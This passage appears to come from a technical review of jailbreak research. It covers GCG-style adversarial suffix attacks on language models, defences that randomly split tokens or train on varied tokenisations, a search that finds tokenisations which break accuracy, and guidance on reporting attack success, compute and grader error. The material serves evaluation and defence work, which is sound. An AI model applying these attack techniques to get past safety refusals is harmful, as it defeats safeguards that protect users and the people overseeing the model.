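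The defence also reduced ordinary performance. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Split text also uses more tokens, which leaves less room for the rest of the conversation. Jain and colleagues tried an adapted suffix, which did no better against the defence than the original ones. But they had optimised it with normal encoding, so the result is only weak evidence of how a search that takes the random splits into account would perform.

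Zheng and colleagues measured how random splits affect scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Among the newer models they tested, Qwen 2.5 lost only 3.7 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 lost 11.6 and OLMo 2 lost 16.3. Their splits may have been finer than those of Jain and colleagues, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the 2023 defence would lower scores today.

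### Training on varied tokenisations

Jain and colleagues speculated that a model trained on randomly split text would learn to refuse requests however the tokeniser splits them. In April 2026, Steger and colleagues tested a related idea, but measured accuracy instead of refusals. They trained their billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends in "o", with each question presented in several random tokenisations.

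They compared several ways of sampling the tokenisations. An existing method, StochasTok, splits a token in two and then splits the parts again. It can never divide "revolution" into re, vol and ution, because the first split would have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is a token. Their own method, Uniform-K, fixes the number of splits and samples with equal probability from all tokenisations of the whole text with that many splits.

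To find the worst case, a program searched for a way to tokenise each question, without changing its text, that would make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. After standard training, this search reduced accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After training with Uniform-K, accuracy under the search was 69.6%. Uniform-K did not reduce accuracy on normally encoded questions, where models scored between 93.8% and 96.2%, depending on how many splits the training used.

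The 69.6% is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The program changes the tokenisation a little at a time and stops when no nearby alternative is better. As with the earlier argument from a failed search, a stronger search might find tokenisations that reduce accuracy further.

Steger and colleagues also tried an approach that needs less compute and doesn't change the weights. They showed a model with about 8 billion parameters ten solved examples before each spelling question. When the question was tokenised randomly, accuracy was 70.3% if the examples had their normal tokenisation and between 80.8% and 81.8% if their tokenisation was varied.

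These experiments cover only question answering, and the search could change only the tokenisation. The training protects against people who can send token IDs, since a text-only service would already encode each question canonically. There is no reason yet to think the training would stop a canonical suffix, which changes the text.

### What to report

An evaluator should say whether the result applies to users who send chat messages, full prompt texts, token IDs or embeddings, and give the exact template and system message. These settings can matter more than the filter. GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 77% to 47% when Beyer and colleagues left out the system message, and from 77% to 71% when they stored the model's weights with 8 bits per number instead of 16. *AdversariaLLM* warns that some templates insert the current date, so the same message can produce different tokens a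 day later.

*Speedbumps* (2026), which uses a GCG-style search to slow down a technique for faster text generation, states that it discards candidates "whose decoded text does not re-tokenise to the same token sequence". This is more detail than many papers give, but it doesn't specify whether the round-trip check covers the suffix or the whole input.

The share of rejected candidates belongs next to the compute figure, because rejecting candidates can reduce the compute a run uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the number of operations in a forward pass as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, that is 1.4 × 10¹² operations. A GCG run that scores 512 candidates at each of 250 steps then needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. If a filter rejects 55% of the candidates and the program doesn't replace them,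 the run needs only about 8 × 10¹⁶, so the compute for two runs with the same number of steps can differ by a factor of more than two.

The compute needed to reach a given success rate also depends on the model's size. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one. But each step on the larger model takes about 14 times as much compute, so most of the difference comes from the model's size, not from greater resistance to the search.

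At the end of the run, the evaluator should put the final text into the conversation, encode the whole conversation again and let the model reply. The report should give the success rate on this re-encoded text next to the rate for the searched tokens, along with the number of replies tested per request. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of replies as successes and the program tests 250 replies per request, it will count as solved about 92% of the requests for which no reply succeeded, assuming the grader's errors are independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for such errors moved the apparently strongest method to last place.

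For the greeting test, a complete entry could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | One chat message; template and system message attached |
| Span checked during the search | Suffix only |
| Candidates rejected | 55%, not replaced |
| Compute per request | 8 × 10¹⁶ operations over 250 steps |
| Success on the searched tokens | 64 of 100 |
| Success on the final text, encoded afresh | 58 of 100 (95% interval: 48% to 68%) |

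The interval is wide because 100 requests is a small sample. Beyer and colleagues calculate that even 75 successes out of 150 are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%. The gap between 64 and 58 successes is easier to interpret because both figures come from the same requests. At least six successes in this test depended on tokens that the final text does not produce. If the program had checked the full conversation at every step, the two figures should have been equal, and any gap would point to a bug.
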